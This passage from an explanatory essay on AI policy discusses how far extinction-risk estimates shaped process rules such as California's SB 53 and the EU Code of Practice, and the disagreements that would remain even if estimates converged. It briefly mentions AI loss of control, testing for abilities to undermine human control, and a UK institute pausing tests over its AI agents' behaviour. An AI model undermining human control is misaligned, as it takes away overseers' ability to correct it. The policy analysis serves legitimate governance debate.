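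They list 15 goals for regulation of this kind, all meant to be worthwhile whatever the risks of AI turn out to be. One is to have independent auditors assess the most advanced models and report their access, methods and findings. Another is to require developers to report serious incidents promptly. If auditors found that a developer's monitoring missed one in ten dangerous actions, a skeptic and someone worried about extinction could both use that figure, though they would draw different conclusions from it about the risk of extinction.

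In February 2025, governments had adopted few of these measures. Casper and colleagues examined seven jurisdictions and found that the European Union had fully adopted nine measures and partly adopted five. The United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety, and Casper and colleagues weren't sure it would survive. None of the seven jurisdictions fully required independent risk assessments.

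The two sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also called for more transparency, monitoring of models after release and a system for reporting harm. Casper and colleagues mainly criticize them for being vague about what regulators should require. Narayanan, who signed the statement, and Kapoor later also recommended "evidence-seeking policies".

Process rules have drawbacks, since developers have to spend time on paperwork and the information might encourage stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies have already promised to take even the most burdensome of these steps, and that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded people to adopt them. This is a fair answer, but it also shows the limits of these rules. A government can learn through them that a model is dangerous, but unless it has also decided what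 to do in that case, it will have to choose a response in a hurry.

### Did extinction estimates shape the rules of 2025 and 2026?

California's governor signed a different bill, SB 53, a year after his veto. Nothing suggests that informed people's estimates of extinction risk had moved closer together by then. The main change was that SB 53 is mostly about process, in Casper and colleagues' terms, whereas the vetoed bill had important substantive limits. SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety plans and report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* notes. It doesn't forbid them to release a model because the risk is too great.

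SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Someone who thought AI could not cause human extinction could still want to prevent such an incident. A developer's duties depend on its revenue and on how much computing power it uses to train a model, not on anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

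The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, published in 2025, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess and reduce. In EU law, a systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm, which can fall far short of extinction. Uuk and colleagues report that nobody had assessed the quality of the evidence for loss of control in a structured way before their study. They concluded that loss of control was "weakly plausible", but stress that this rating describes the quality of the evidence and doesn't mean the probability is low. The EU therefore adopted the code without an agreed probability or a systematic review of the evidence.

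Uuk and colleagues don't think the EU was wrong to do so. They argue that the possible harm is irreversible and the evidence can be improved, so regulators should pay for more realistic tests, independent evaluators and better monitoring. They also warn regulators not to take resources away from risks with stronger evidence. It is hard to follow both pieces of advice without some idea of how likely loss of control is, so an estimate might still help a regulator set its budget.

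Companies have mostly written their own rules for managing AI risk. Twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that risk management was still largely voluntary, although a few governments have begun to make such practices legal requirements. Google DeepMind, for example, has committed to testing its models for abilities that they could use to undermine human control. This commitment depends on what a model can do, so the company can keep it without settling the probability of extinction.

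In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute paused its riskiest security tests because of how its AI agents had behaved. That behavior was reason enough to pause, whether the risk of extinction was 0.1% or 25%.

Estimates of extinction risk may still have influenced these decisions indirectly. Legislators might never have considered loss of control if prominent researchers had not warned that it could be fatal. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people mostly use the estimates to signal that some experts take the risk seriously. An estimate of 5% does this about as well as an estimate of 25%.

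Governments do sometimes need better estimates. Reporting incidents, assessing risks and pausing a few tests impose little burden. The estimates matter far more for a halt, which neither California nor the EU has adopted. One reason may be that nobody could show that the risk was high enough. If so, governments have acted mainly where the disagreement about extinction didn't matter, and their success is no evidence that they could handle a choice that depended on it.

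### What people would still disagree about

Even if everyone accepted that the risk was 10%, many would still oppose restrictions on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they see no clear way to quantify the harm of breaking that principle. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed SB 1047 did so mainly because they felt the government was exceeding its authority. Agreement on the 10% figure would weaken this objection, because the belief would no longer be controversial. But some would still think a one in ten chance of disaster doesn't entitle the state to decide who may build software, just as people who agree about the death toll from alcohol disagree about whether to ban it.

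People also disagree about whether restrictions would work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the knowledge needed to build powerful models is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper, so a government would need ever harsher measures to keep the technology limited to a few developers. They expect that successful restrictions would also create dangers. If most applications relied on the same model, one flaw would affect all of them, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, and fewer safety researchers would have close access to the best models. A supporter of restrictions could answer that only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models today, and that even an imperfect barrier would delay the technology's spread. Experience with export controls and licensing could help settle this disagreement, but another survey about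 extinction would not.

The costs are no easier to estimate, because nobody knows how many diseases AI might help cure in the next decade or how many jobs it might destroy.

Trust in regulators and companies affects all these judgments. Participants in the 2023 project spent 50 to 100 hours on it, and Karger thinks most of them understood one another's arguments by the end. Even so, answering the most informative short-term question the institute found would be expected to narrow the gap between the two sides' estimates, roughly 25 percentage points, by only about one point. Karger suspects the two sides see the world differently in general, including whether regulators usually respond well to problems. In the 2022 tournament, people who worried more about one threat to humanity also tended to worry more about the others. People who expect regulators to be slow or to serve the companies they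 oversee will doubt a licensing system at any level of risk, while those who think companies will hide their failures will want outside inspections even if the risk of extinction is tiny.

International rivalry can prevent action even when governments trust the same estimates. Suppose two rival powers agree that the risk is 25% if both keep developing AI, 20% if only one stops and 5% if both stop. Each would rather both stop than both continue. But a government that stopped alone would lower the risk by only five percentage points and might give its rival a large economic and military advantage. Unless each can check that the other has stopped, both may continue. They could check by inspecting data centers, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to become less practical as training costs fall.
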